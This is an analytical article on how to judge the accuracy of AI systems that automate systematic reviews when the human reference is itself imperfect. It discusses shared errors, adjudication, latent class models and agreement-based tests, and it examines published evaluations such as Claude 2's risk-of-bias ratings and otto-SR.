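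For yes-or-no items, the score is below the system's true accuracy if the system shares fewer than half of the reference's errors, and above it if it shares more than half. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a version that also covers items with several possible answers. Agreement with the reference is a lower limit on a system's accuracy if, on the items the reference gets wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any one wrong answer. They could check this assumption on tasks where a rule generates the right answers. In a real review nobody has those answers, so the assumption needs other evidence.

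An imperfect reference can distort measured sensitivity far more than it distorts overall agreement. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are eligible, and the reviewers keep 18 of them along with ten ineligible ones. A perfect system keeps all 20 eligible records but matches only 18 of the 28 that the reviewers kept, so its measured sensitivity is 64%, even though its overall agreement is 98.8% and its measured specificity is 99.8%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a similar pattern for medical tests when both the test and the reference depend on unreliable expert readings. Uncorrected sensitivity and specificity were both too low, by amounts that depended on how common the abnormality was and on the experts' kappa.

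All of these calculations assume that each item has a right answer. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 items are judgements on which competent reviewers split evenly, and that the system and the reviewers all get the other 900 right. The system would then agree with a given reviewer on about 950 items, whatever it decided about the 100. It would seem to be wrong 5% of the time even though nobody had made a factual error.

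### Where shared errors come from

Developers often improve a system by trying prompts on finished reviews and keeping the one that best matches the human decisions. Suppose a human team wrongly rejected trials with three weeks of follow-up, although its protocol allowed them. A prompt that leads the system to reject those trials too will score higher than one that follows the protocol, so the developer keeps it. Training a model on past decisions also teaches it the reviewers' errors.

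Some mistakes, such as mistyped digits, aren't passed on this way because they have no pattern for a model to learn. Xu, Walder and Xu cite research from 1970 in which a model that imitated experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts, probably because it picked up their general approach without their lapses. So tuning on human decisions should remove some carelessness but preserve habits, such as always treating an unclear description of randomisation as good enough.

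A language model may also have seen the reviewers' ratings in its training data, since Cochrane publishes its reviews, and could repeat a rating without working it out from the trial report. Even if it hasn't seen them, the model and the reviewers can misread the same badly written abstract. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that errors in the reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err in the same direction on the same patients.

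### Claude 2 and Cochrane's risk-of-bias ratings

An early test of a language model led to a dispute about this problem. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) had Claude 2 rate 100 randomised trials with RoB 2. The trials came from 78 Cochrane reviews, whose published ratings were the reference standard. Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023 and the team ran the test in February 2024, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

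Claude received the text of each trial's main article and, where one existed, a shortened version of its protocol or registry entry. It rated each of the five sources of bias with a separate prompt, then gave an overall rating. The team ran everything three times and used the most common answer. The prompts explained how to do the assessment without naming RoB 2, to make it harder for Claude to recall Cochrane's ratings from its training data.

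Claude's overall rating matched Cochrane's for 41 of the 100 trials, with a weighted kappa of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.38). For individual sources of bias, kappa ranged from 0.10 for selective reporting to 0.31 for missing data. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried Claude 3 a month later and found an overall kappa of 0.19. They concluded that Claude's ratings could not replace human ones.

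In a letter to the journal, a critic argued that the reference was too noisy to judge the model by. Experienced human raters had reached a kappa of only 0.16 with one another on RoB 2, so the model's 0.22 might reflect a poor model, a poor reference or both. The critic wanted the model compared with the consensus of an expert panel that had tried out its rules beforehand. The critic also objected that Cochrane's reviewers could consult full protocols and supplementary files, while Claude had only the article and a summary, so some disagreements might have come from missing information.

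The researchers replied that their article had already discussed the unreliable reference. They wrote that an expert panel would have taken considerably more time and money, and that Cochrane's ratings were the best feasible standard. They accepted that the information was slightly unequal, but said they could not have supplied every document for 100 trials and that Claude had struggled with very long protocols.

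The critic is right that a kappa of 0.22 does not measure how often Claude was wrong, but that doesn't mean Claude was as good as the human raters. The original study contains some evidence that it wasn't. On 18 ratings, either Claude said low risk and Cochrane said high risk, or the reverse. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared both justifications with the trial documents and agreed with Cochrane six times and never with Claude. In the other 12 cases, they would have chosen the middle rating, "some concerns".

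By this check, Claude was wrong all 18 times and Cochrane 12 times. Cochrane's errors were strikingly frequent, but they don't account for Claude's errors on these ratings. The team does not report hiding the source of each rating during the check, so the results could have favoured Cochrane. In some of its other disagreements with Cochrane, Claude made plain factual errors, such as failing to notice that a trial had no protocol.

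The unequal information was unfair if the test was meant to compare the model's judgment of evidence with a person's, because both need the same documents for that. But a review team deciding whether to use the system as it stands can fairly count trouble with long protocols against it. Agreement was mostly similar for trials with and without a protocol or registry entry, which suggests that access to these documents made little difference, but only 16 trials had neither.

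A system's accuracy score can depend on which human reviewers it is compared with. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared AI ratings with two sets of human ratings. Accuracy, averaged over six parts of the assessment, was 65.2% against Cochrane's published ratings and 74.2% against those of the study's own reviewers. The confidence intervals overlap, but a developer could still report only the higher figure.

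More careful language would prevent some of this confusion. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to "sensitivity" and "specificity" when a laboratory can only compare its test with another imperfect one. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, likewise describe their planned study as measuring agreement with human reviewers. This label is accurate, but a buyer still needs to know how often the system is wrong.

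### Adjudicating only the disagreements

The most obvious remedy is adjudication, in which another person decides which answer is right. To save work, evaluators often adjudicate only the items on which the system and the human reviewers disagree, and count every agreement as correct. The next table shows what happens if the system and the reviewers each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, including 50 that both get wrong, and the adjudicator never makes a mistake.

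| True situation | Items | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | Both right |
| Both wrong | 50 | Both right |
| Only the system wrong | 50 | System wrong |
| Only the human reviewers wrong | 50 | Human reviewers wrong |

Each side appears to have made 50 mistakes, so both look 95% right when both are 90% right. Even a perfect adjudicator can't prevent this, because the adjudicator never sees the 50 errors the two sides share.

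Errors that the system and the human reviewers share go uncounted for both, so the difference between their error counts stays the same. But the percentage difference can mislead. If the system made 80 mistakes and the reviewers made 100, with 50 in common, the evaluator would count 30 for the system and 50 for the reviewers. The system would then appear to make 40% fewer errors, when the true figure is 20%.

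Comparing two systems in this way is less reliable, because they may share different numbers of errors with the human reviewers. In the earlier example, the system that was 95% right would score 95.5%, and the one that was 90% right but shared half the reference's errors would score 95%. Adjudication would restore the correct order but shrink the gap from five points to half a point.

The bias is smaller when there are many possible wrong answers. If the system enters 12 deaths, the human reviewer enters 17 and the paper gives 15, the mismatch sends the item to the adjudicator, who can mark both wrong. RoB 2 has three ratings, so Claude and Cochrane could disagree and both be wrong, which is how the 12 ratings on which both were judged wrong were found. Nobody would have checked those ratings if both had made the same mistake.

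People who evaluate medical tests call this method discrepancy analysis, and they have long distrusted it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference and reported that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. In March 2003, the US FDA released draft guidance that called the method inadequate on its own for reliably estimating a new test's value, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*.

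Investigating disagreements still helps explain what went wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, followed up mismatches with further laboratory tests and reported the results, but did not use them to recalculate the panel's accuracy. Evaluators of automated reviews could do the same. They should be especially careful with headline figures for how often adjudicators sided with the machine, since the evaluation of otto-SR also used adjudication.

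### Blind adjudication of agreements too

An adjudicator has to check agreements as well as disagreements to find errors that the human reviewers and the system share. The evaluator first removes anything that shows whether an answer came from a person or the system. The adjudicator then applies the review's written rules to the study report, ideally before seeing either answer, since two matching answers might discourage a careful check. If there are too many items to check, the adjudicator can check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

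In the example above there are 900 agreements. A random sample of 90 should contain about five shared errors, which scales up to 50 among all 900. Adding the 50 mistakes found among the disagreements gives the system 100 errors in total and the correct estimated accuracy of 90%. But the 95% confidence interval for the rate of shared errors runs from about 2% to 12%, so the system's accuracy could be between about 84% and 93%. A larger sample would narrow this range.

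Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe similar modifications for medical tests, but say more research is needed on whether these changes remove enough of the bias. An adjudicator can still make the same mistake as everyone else, especially when the report is misleading. Random sampling settles which items to check, but doesn't make the adjudicator more accurate.

*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* is a good model for a blind check. Three scientists looked for contradictory statements in 50 retracted trial reports and 50 unretracted ones without knowing which were which. They found 348 contradictions in the retracted reports and 131 in the others. If they had read only the retracted ones, they would not have known how many contradictions to expect in ordinary reports. The result also shows a limit of adjudication, because a report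 that contradicts itself may not contain a right answer.

When reviewers are making judgements, a new panel adds another opinion. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials using RoB2* used an assessment by three experts as the gold standard for Claude 2, much as the critic of the other Claude study proposed. A panel that has agreed on its rules is probably more consistent than ratings gathered from 78 different reviews. But in the physiotherapy study described earlier, a well-prepared panel's overall ratings barely agreed with Cochrane's, so Claude's score could have been very different if it had been compared with another panel.

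It would help if adjudicators decided whether each answer is defensible under the written rules, rather than which answer is right. A system that left out the Lima trial would then lose no points for disagreeing with a team that kept it, but it would lose points if its stated reason was that the trial had not randomised anyone.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Latent class models are meant to work without an answer key. They treat the right answers as unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among several raters. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version in 1979. It starts by treating the majority answer to each item as provisionally right and scores each rater against it. It then re-estimates the most likely answer to each item, giving more weight to raters with better scores, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

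For three raters with independent errors, a simple case needs only arithmetic. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, and define skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that someone who guesses has a skill of 0 and someone who is always right has a skill of 1. The formula for expected agreement then becomes:

2 × agreement − 1 = one rater's skill × the other rater's skill

With a system and two human reviewers, there are three such equations and three unknown skills. Solving for the system gives:

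(system's skill)² = (2*A*₁ − 1) × (2*A*₂ − 1) ÷ (2*A*₁₂ − 1)

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the system's agreement with each reviewer, and *A*₁₂ is the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose the system agrees with each reviewer on 86% of items, and the reviewers agree with each other on 82%. Then 0.72 × 0.72 ÷ 0.64 = 0.81, so the system's skill is 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. The same method gives an accuracy of 90% for each reviewer. These are the correct figures for the earlier example, calculated without looking up the right answer for any item.

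Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, so the method fails. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if both rate two sets of items with different proportions of "yes" answers. Each rater's accuracy must also be the same in both sets, which is doubtful when the sets come from reviews on different topics.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose the two reviewers are each 90% right but share half their errors, perhaps because they trained together. They now agree with each other on 90% of items. The system is still 95% right and its errors are independent of theirs, so it still agrees with each of them on 86%.

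| | True accuracy | Estimate if reviewers' errors are independent | Estimate if reviewers share half their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Each reviewer | 90% | 90% | 95% |

The reviewers' shared mistakes raise the model's estimate of their reliability, which reverses the ranking. The same error would favour the machines if an evaluator compared one human reviewer with two systems built on the same language model.

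Some statistical models allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to specify how raters share them. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A good fit therefore doesn't show which assumption is right. For matters of judgement, the method is misleading even when raters are independent, because it assumes that a right answer exists and tends to treat whatever most raters prefer as that answer.

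### Comparing the system with how well people agree

An evaluator can check whether a system disagrees with human reviewers more than they disagree with one another, instead of checking how often it is right. If two reviewers agree on 82% of items, a system that also agrees with each of them on 82% may be a reasonable substitute for either.

The agreement between people also limits how accurate they can be. Xu, Walder and Xu prove that the average person's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between people, provided that one person being right never makes another less likely to be right. If agreement is 82%, the limit is about 90.6%. A system that matched the majority answer of a large group 93% of the time would then be more accurate than the average member, as long as it did not share too many of the majority's errors. Because the difference is small, their method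 would give no assurance that it was real with 1,000 items, but about 99% confidence with 10,000.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a language model can replace the human annotators who label or rate items. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test sets each annotator aside in turn. For every item, it compares how well the model and that person agree with the remaining annotators, and counts a tie in favour of both.

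Suppose that, over 100 items, the model agrees better with the remaining reviewers on 10, the person agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. The model is at least as good as the person on 85 items, and the person is at least as good as the model on 90, so their scores are 0.85 and 0.90. Because a model costs less to use, the test subtracts a margin from the person's score. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers. With a margin of 0.2, the model's score must exceed 0.70 by more than chance could explain, and 0.85 does (*p* is about 0.002). The model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them.

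Without a margin, the model in this example would fail. The margin is also largest for experts, because they cost the most. A pass at 0.2 therefore shows that the model is acceptable given its lower cost, but only by a particular standard, which might not be appropriate for a review that affects patients' treatment.

A system can't score higher on the test by being better than the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with fixed categories, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority answer. If two of three extractors enter a standard error as a standard deviation, a model that enters the correct number only ties with all three, while a model that repeats the mistake beats the extractor who was right. If all three make the mistake, the correct model loses to every one of them. Weak annotators can also make a model look good, so the test's developers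 want researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. For when only one expert is available, they offer a version that compares how close the model and some non-experts come to the expert's answers, but incompetent non-experts would make it easy to pass.

The test also requires the same people to rate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, so it would suit reviews where different pairs of people handle different batches. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human answers each, replaces one answer per item with the model's, and measures how much the agreement changes. The default allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so an agreement coefficient of 0.60 among people could fall to 0.56.

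Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. One dataset of images had independent correct labels against which to check the verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for simple factual questions, but the developers acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test that relies on human answers.

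The test is meaningless when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because adding one more random answer made little difference. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Experienced raters have scored below that on RoB 2, so a team that wants to test a system on risk of bias should probably first write instructions for its own members, as the raters in the cannabis review did.

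Results for one kind of question may also not carry over to another. When Calderon and colleagues analysed ratings of skin lesions by feature, all the models they tried passed when rating colour but struggled with shape. A system could likewise pass when judging how a trial generated its random sequence but fail when judging whether missing data mattered, so evaluators should test these judgements separately.

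### Planted errors and outside records

Evaluators can score some items without an answer key from human reviewers by planting errors themselves. They can change some numbers in a carefully checked extraction form, or add ineligible studies to a set of papers, and then measure what percentage of these errors a reviewer or system catches.

The same exercise can give a rough estimate of how many errors were already there. If the system also finds 18 real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20 in total. But real errors are often harder to find. A misplaced decimal point is easy to plant and easy to spot, whereas a standard error entered as a standard deviation may look ordinary. Planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes that reviewers are known to make.

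An evaluator can test whether a model is relying on memory by changing the trial report instead of the form. Suppose a published trial had 30 deaths, and the evaluator changes that number to 34 throughout the report and updates everything calculated from it. A model that still extracts 30 has probably recalled the original report or a review of it. It could also have worked out 30 from a total the evaluator forgot to change, so the altered report has to be consistent.

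Planted errors are much less useful for testing judgements. An evaluator can plant a rating that breaks a written rule, such as low risk for unsealed envelopes when the rules require sealed ones, but cannot plant a wrong answer to a question the rules leave open.

Records from outside the review provide another check on facts. A trial registry may give the planned primary outcome, the number of participants and sometimes the results. With data on individual patients, an evaluator can recalculate an average or count the deaths. The evaluator should choose the items and decide which record takes priority before seeing the system's answers, then check both the system's and the human reviewers' answers against the records. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a similar approach for medical tests, in which a fixed rule combines several imperfect references. The rule leaves out the test under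 evaluation so that its results don't affect the standard used to judge it.

Evaluators need to consult these records for agreements as well as disagreements. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* gathered antibody results, further laboratory tests and hospital records for patients whose rapid test disagreed with the laboratory reference. This can correct mistakes among the disagreements, but it misses errors that both tests share, just as adjudicating only disagreements does in a systematic review. The study also adjusted its estimates statistically for an imperfect reference, which at least makes the assumed error rates explicit.

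Outside records can be wrong too, or describe a different stage of the trial. A registry entry with 48 deaths and an article with 45 may both be correct if the investigators counted at different times. Many trials lack accessible patient data, and those that share it may be better run and easier to extract data from than the rest. Even with complete patient data, reviewers can reach different judgements, as the rhBMP-2 reviews showed.

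### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

Before choosing a remedy, evaluators need to separate the items that the report and written rules can settle from those they cannot. A single score covering both would be hard to interpret, whichever method produced it.

| Remedy | For factual errors | For judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicating only disagreements | Shows who was wrong on those items, but hides shared errors and overstates accuracy | Gives the adjudicator's preference |
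| Blind adjudication of all items or a random sample | The best general measure, if the adjudicator can find the right answer in the documents | Can show whether an answer is defensible, but not that it is the only right one |
| Latent class models | Useful with enough raters whose errors are independent; can reverse a ranking otherwise | Unsuitable, because they treat a common preference as the truth |
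| Comparison with human agreement, including the alternative annotator test | Limited, because a system can lose points for correcting the majority | Well suited to asking whether a system behaves like another competent reviewer, if people agree enough to begin with |
| Planted errors | Well suited to the kinds of error planted | Useful only for ratings that break a written rule |
| Registries and patient-level data | Well suited where the record covers the same people, outcome and time | Can supply a missing fact, but cannot decide the question |

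## What tests of automated reviews have found

otto-SR has the most impressive published results of any automated review system. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues described it in a preprint in June 2025, which they have since revised. The system screens records, extracts data and rates risk of bias. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists its models as GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both of which OpenAI released in the first half of 2025. It also notes that the developers had still not released the tool publicly in 2026.

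### otto-SR's four tests

The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes four phases:

| Phase | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
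| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | Original extraction after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accurate | 79.7% accurate |
| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Original ratings after blinded adjudication | Gwet's AC2 of 0.98 (RoB 2), 0.95 (Newcastle-Ottawa, for observational studies) and 0.74 (QUADAS-2, for diagnostic studies) | Not compared |
| 4. Reproducing and updating reviews | 12 Cochrane reviews, 146,276 records | The published reviews, with two people checking discrepancies | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

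The people in the first two phases were graduate-level researchers. Cao's 2026 conference abstract describes their method as a traditional dual workflow, so the comparison is with pairs of researchers.

Phase 1 compared the screening decisions of the human researchers and otto-SR with those of another team, the original reviewers. The researchers kept 81.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included, while otto-SR kept nearly all of them. The difference of 0.2 points in specificity comes to roughly 65 of the 32,357 records, so otto-SR added little extra reading.

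This is good evidence that otto-SR can reproduce a published review's selection better than graduate-level researchers can, but weaker evidence about which of them was right more often. Suppose 10% of the included studies were ineligible under the reviews' own rules, a smaller share than Ford and colleagues found in most of the reviews they checked. A perfect screener would reject those studies and so have a measured sensitivity of 90%. To reach 96.7%, otto-SR would have had to keep at least two-thirds of them. It might do that because it applied a vague criterion the way the original team did, or because the published reviews were in GPT-4.1's training data.

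Phase 2 has a better answer key because adjudicators had reviewed the original extraction. otto-SR got 6.9% of the data points wrong, compared with 20.3% for the researchers. The researchers' error rate is plausible, since the trial of extraction methods described earlier found an error rate of 15% even when two people worked independently.

The abstract doesn't identify the adjudicators or explain how they chose which items to check. If they checked only the items on which otto-SR and the original reviewers differed, any mistake those two shared would have stayed in the answer key. A researcher who entered the right number would then have been marked wrong, and otto-SR marked right. Shared mistakes would have had to affect about 6.7% of all the data points, with the researchers right every time, to account for the whole 13.4-point gap. That seems unlikely, but fewer shared mistakes could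 still have exaggerated the gap.

*meta-pipe* adds that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as a judge, which usually means that a model decides whether two answers match. The evaluation could still have included human adjudication, with the model comparing the answers first and people settling the mismatches it found. But those people would not have seen any mismatch the model missed.

The risk-of-bias figures in phase 3 aren't comparable with the kappa of 0.16 among experienced raters using RoB 2, although they look much higher. The phase 3 figures use AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Like AC1, it can be high even if a system misses every problem trial, as long as most trials are at low risk. Nothing suggests that this happened with otto-SR, but readers would need the full table of ratings to rule it out. To compare the system with human raters,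 they would also need the humans' scores against the same key.

### The 50 additional studies

In Phase 4, the test closest to real use, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analyses of a whole issue of Cochrane reviews in two days. According to Cao's conference abstract, the same work would take people about 12 work-years. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64.

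Some of the 50 additional studies may have come out after the original searches, because the team updated the reviews as well as reproducing them. The abstract doesn't count these newer studies separately, so the 50 can't all be assumed to be human oversights. The first version of the abstract, which Price (2025) reposted under the title *Research Article (preprint)*, gave a median of two studies per review that the original authors had "likely missed". The 50 studies average about four per review, so either a few reviews account for most of them or many are newer than the original searches.

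The published totals also conflict. According to a promotional page for otto-SR, it found all 64 original studies and 54 more, which makes 118 rather than 114. Both that page and the abstract report a median of 0 wrongly excluded studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the formula most statistical software uses, an upper quartile of 0.25 across 12 reviews means three reviews lost at least one eligible study. The total would be 114 if otto-SR had found 60 of the original 64 studies, but that is a guess.

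The new meta-analyses found statistically significant effects in two reviews that had originally reported none, while the effect in a third review was no longer significant. Two people had verified the screening and extraction behind these analyses, so the results reflect the combined work of the system and its checkers.

A newly significant result doesn't mean the original review was wrong. Suppose a review found a benefit of 5 minutes with a standard error of 3, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 10.9. Doubling the data without changing the average effect would reduce the standard error to 2.1 and give an interval from 0.8 to 9.2. The result would then be significant even if the original reviewers had made no mistakes. To tell mistakes apart from the effect of newer studies, someone would have to rerun the three analyses using only studies that were available when the original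 reviewers searched.

In a smaller project, described in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), AI agents repeated the study selection for a 2021 meta-analysis of first-line treatments for metastatic colorectal cancer, using the same eligibility criteria. The agents found 22 of the 29 trials in the original, and the other seven were not in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They also found 17 eligible trials that the original had left out.

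But the agents often disagreed about what the criteria meant. They agreed to include only 12 of the 22 original trials they found, and they split on nine. Two human reviewers settled the disputed cases and judged 24 trials eligible, including those nine. So about 15 of the 17 additional trials were probably included because of a human decision. Some may be trials that the original team missed, while others may be trials it considered and rejected because it interpreted the criteria differently.

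### Screening with other models

Other tests have found high sensitivity, though most included few eligible studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, published in August 2026, compared the decisions of three older models with those of human reviewers in five review projects. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the project, and would have reduced reviewers' reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 would have reduced it further but kept only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies.

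One of the projects had only 20 eligible studies, so each missed study lowers sensitivity by five points. Even if a model kept all 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 83%. A review team that must find every eligible study needs a larger test.

*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports a sensitivity of 100% for studies that ended up in a living review (one that its authors keep updating), with about 80% less screening work. The team reached this score by repeatedly revising its prompts, so the score is most informative when measured on records that were not used in the revision.

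High accuracy can also mislead because most records are ineligible. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which GPT-4 matched human accuracy on some tasks, but no longer did so once the researchers adjusted for chance agreement and the imbalance between eligible and ineligible records.

In a test of searching, a system called TrialMind found between 71% and 83% of the studies in 100 published reviews, while searches written by people for comparison found 14% to 23%. The original reviewers had by definition found all of these studies, because the answer key was the list of studies they had included. The human searches in the test were therefore far weaker than a real review team's, and beating them shows little about whether TrialMind could replace a specialist.

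### Why models and people disagree about screening

In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) read disagreements between models and people one by one to learn why a model rejected a study that people kept, which a sensitivity figure doesn't show. They had small, cheap models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, screen the titles and abstracts of 1,044 papers from six software engineering reviews. They compared the models' decisions with a human consensus in four of the reviews and with one researcher's decisions in the other two.

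They sorted 108 disagreements into seven causes:

| Cause | Example or explanation | Model rejected, people kept | Model kept, people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference about the topic | The model assumed something incorrect about what the paper covered | 14 | 22 |
| Topic not the main focus | The paper was about something closely related | 5 | 18 |
| Unclear boundary of a term | Whether Volvo Trucks is part of the software industry | 12 | 7 |
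| Information missing from the abstract | A paper on estimating software effort did not mention expert judgement | 10 | 3 |
| Too much weight on a keyword | The model kept a diabetes study because it mentioned open-source software | 0 | 8 |
| Human error | The people had made the mistake | 4 | 1 |
| Combination of criteria | The problem lay in how the separate criteria fitted together | 4 | 0 |

(These are the sums from the paper's own table. Its text gives slightly lower totals for two of the causes.)

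Wrong inferences and keywords account for 44 of the 108 disagreements, and most of these look like factual errors by the models. Another 32 came from unclear terms or uninformative abstracts, where competent people might also have differed. For instance, one researcher counted any company that develops software as part of the software industry. That definition is defensible, but a model could use a narrower one and exclude Volvo Trucks without misreading anything.

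The researchers attributed only five disagreements to human error. That count is probably too low, because they were judging their own teams' decisions and could see which answer had come from a person. They also examined only disagreements, so they missed any mistakes that people and models shared.

Mäntylä and colleagues report kappas between 0.52 and 0.77 for the six reviews, but two of these figures look better than they should. In one review, Gemini took almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that a study had taken place in the software industry. The other reviews included a paper if any model kept it. Under that rule, the models would have kept 228 of this review's 445 papers, while the researcher kept 33, and kappa would have been 0.13. The team instead required three models to agree, which reduced the number to 43 and raised kappa to 0.77. They disclose this, but someone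 who had fixed the rule in advance would have got 0.13.

The other problem seems to be a mistake in the reported kappa. In a review of generative AI in education, people kept eight of 100 papers and the models kept 23. Even if the models had kept all eight, they would have disagreed with the people on 15 papers, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.45, but the paper reports 0.71.

### Data extraction with other models

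otto-SR's accuracy of 93.1% is well above what some teams obtained with similar models. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, built a system that extracts data without human help. They developed it with GPT-4o on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, where it scored 72.6%. They then tested it with OpenAI's o3 on five trials from an updated search, which two people had extracted independently before settling their differences. On these, o3 was 75.3% accurate.

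Errors in the two reviewers' agreed answers can't explain most of the shortfall. If one answer in ten had been wrong, a perfect system would still have scored 90%. o3 supplied a value for 93.5% of the items the reviewers required but the correct value for only 74.9%, so about one in five of the values it supplied was wrong. It did worse on numbers than on text such as countries or drug names. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because numbers had to match exactly, while two people judged whether text had the same meaning.

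The same team also tested GPT-4o on ten psoriasis trials from an earlier study, where it scored 84.4%. After the team changed the method so that the model extracted a few items at a time, it scored 96.3% on the same trials. The higher score is a less reliable guide to future performance because the team made the change to fix omissions it had already noticed. Together, the results show that accuracy depends heavily on which trials and items a review needs, so a system that reaches 96% in one review may be much less accurate in the next.

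*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini extracted data from 58 trials in six meta-analyses. To avoid repeating mistakes in the published meta-analyses, the study compared the models' output with a fresh extraction from the trial reports, checked by two trained staff. The data the models extracted were mostly correct, but their main weakness was that they left out a good deal. Prompts that named the outcomes of interest raised the share of required items they found by up to 15%.

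In the consultancy records that Rice and colleagues examined, human extractors also missed data far more often than they entered a wrong value. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong values, because a checker who compares each extracted value with the paper won't come across a value that nobody extracted.

In the same test, Gemini labelled all the extractions as right or wrong, including its own, without seeing which model had produced them. Two people then labelled 900 of the same fields without seeing Gemini's labels, and theirs matched 96% of the time. This suggests that a language model can judge whether an extracted value matches an answer key, though deciding whether the key is right is much harder.

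### The COVID-19 modelling papers

The extraction test with the most papers here comes from outside clinical medicine. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on all 536 papers in a review of agent-based models of COVID-19, which simulate the behaviour of individual people. Human reviewers had filled in 21 fields for each paper, such as whether its code was available. Two people worked on each paper and agreed on 74% of the answers on average, and a third settled the rest. Against the final answers, GPT-4.1 scored 78% and GPT-5 scored 82%.

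The 74% is how often two human reviewers agreed with each other, while the 82% is how often GPT-5 matched the final answer, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 did better than the reviewers. If the third reviewer always chose one of the pair's two answers, the average reviewer matched the final answer on 87% of items, which is the 74% where the pair agreed plus half of the remaining 26%. That figure is biased in the reviewers' favor because their own answers helped decide the final one. A fair comparison would need a new person to extract data from the same papers without contributing to the answer key.

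The scoring was also generous to the models. They earned partial credit for finding some of the items in a list. In free-text fields, the formula divides the number of matching words by the length of the shorter answer, so a model that named one of two software platforms would get full marks. The human figure probably doesn't include such credit, because it comes from software that flagged conflicting entries.

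Accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across the fields and was lowest for the more complex or subjective ones. Cinar and colleagues suggest that when two models agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong. That is a reasonable way to decide what to recheck, but both models came from OpenAI and could easily have misread a question in the same way, so someone still has to check the paper.

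Even so, each model's run cost less than $10, while the human extraction took about a year. At that price, a review team might well want a model's answers as a second opinion, even if it wouldn't rely on them alone.

### Tests of whole reviews

Tests of single steps can miss errors that build up across steps, because a study lost in the search can't be recovered later. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that follows a review from search to written conclusions. It contains 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, 86 of which are for testing. A system receives the research question and its PICO elements, searches a collection of 140,585 articles, and writes a report that lists the studies it included. The benchmark then compares this list with the one in the published meta-analysis.

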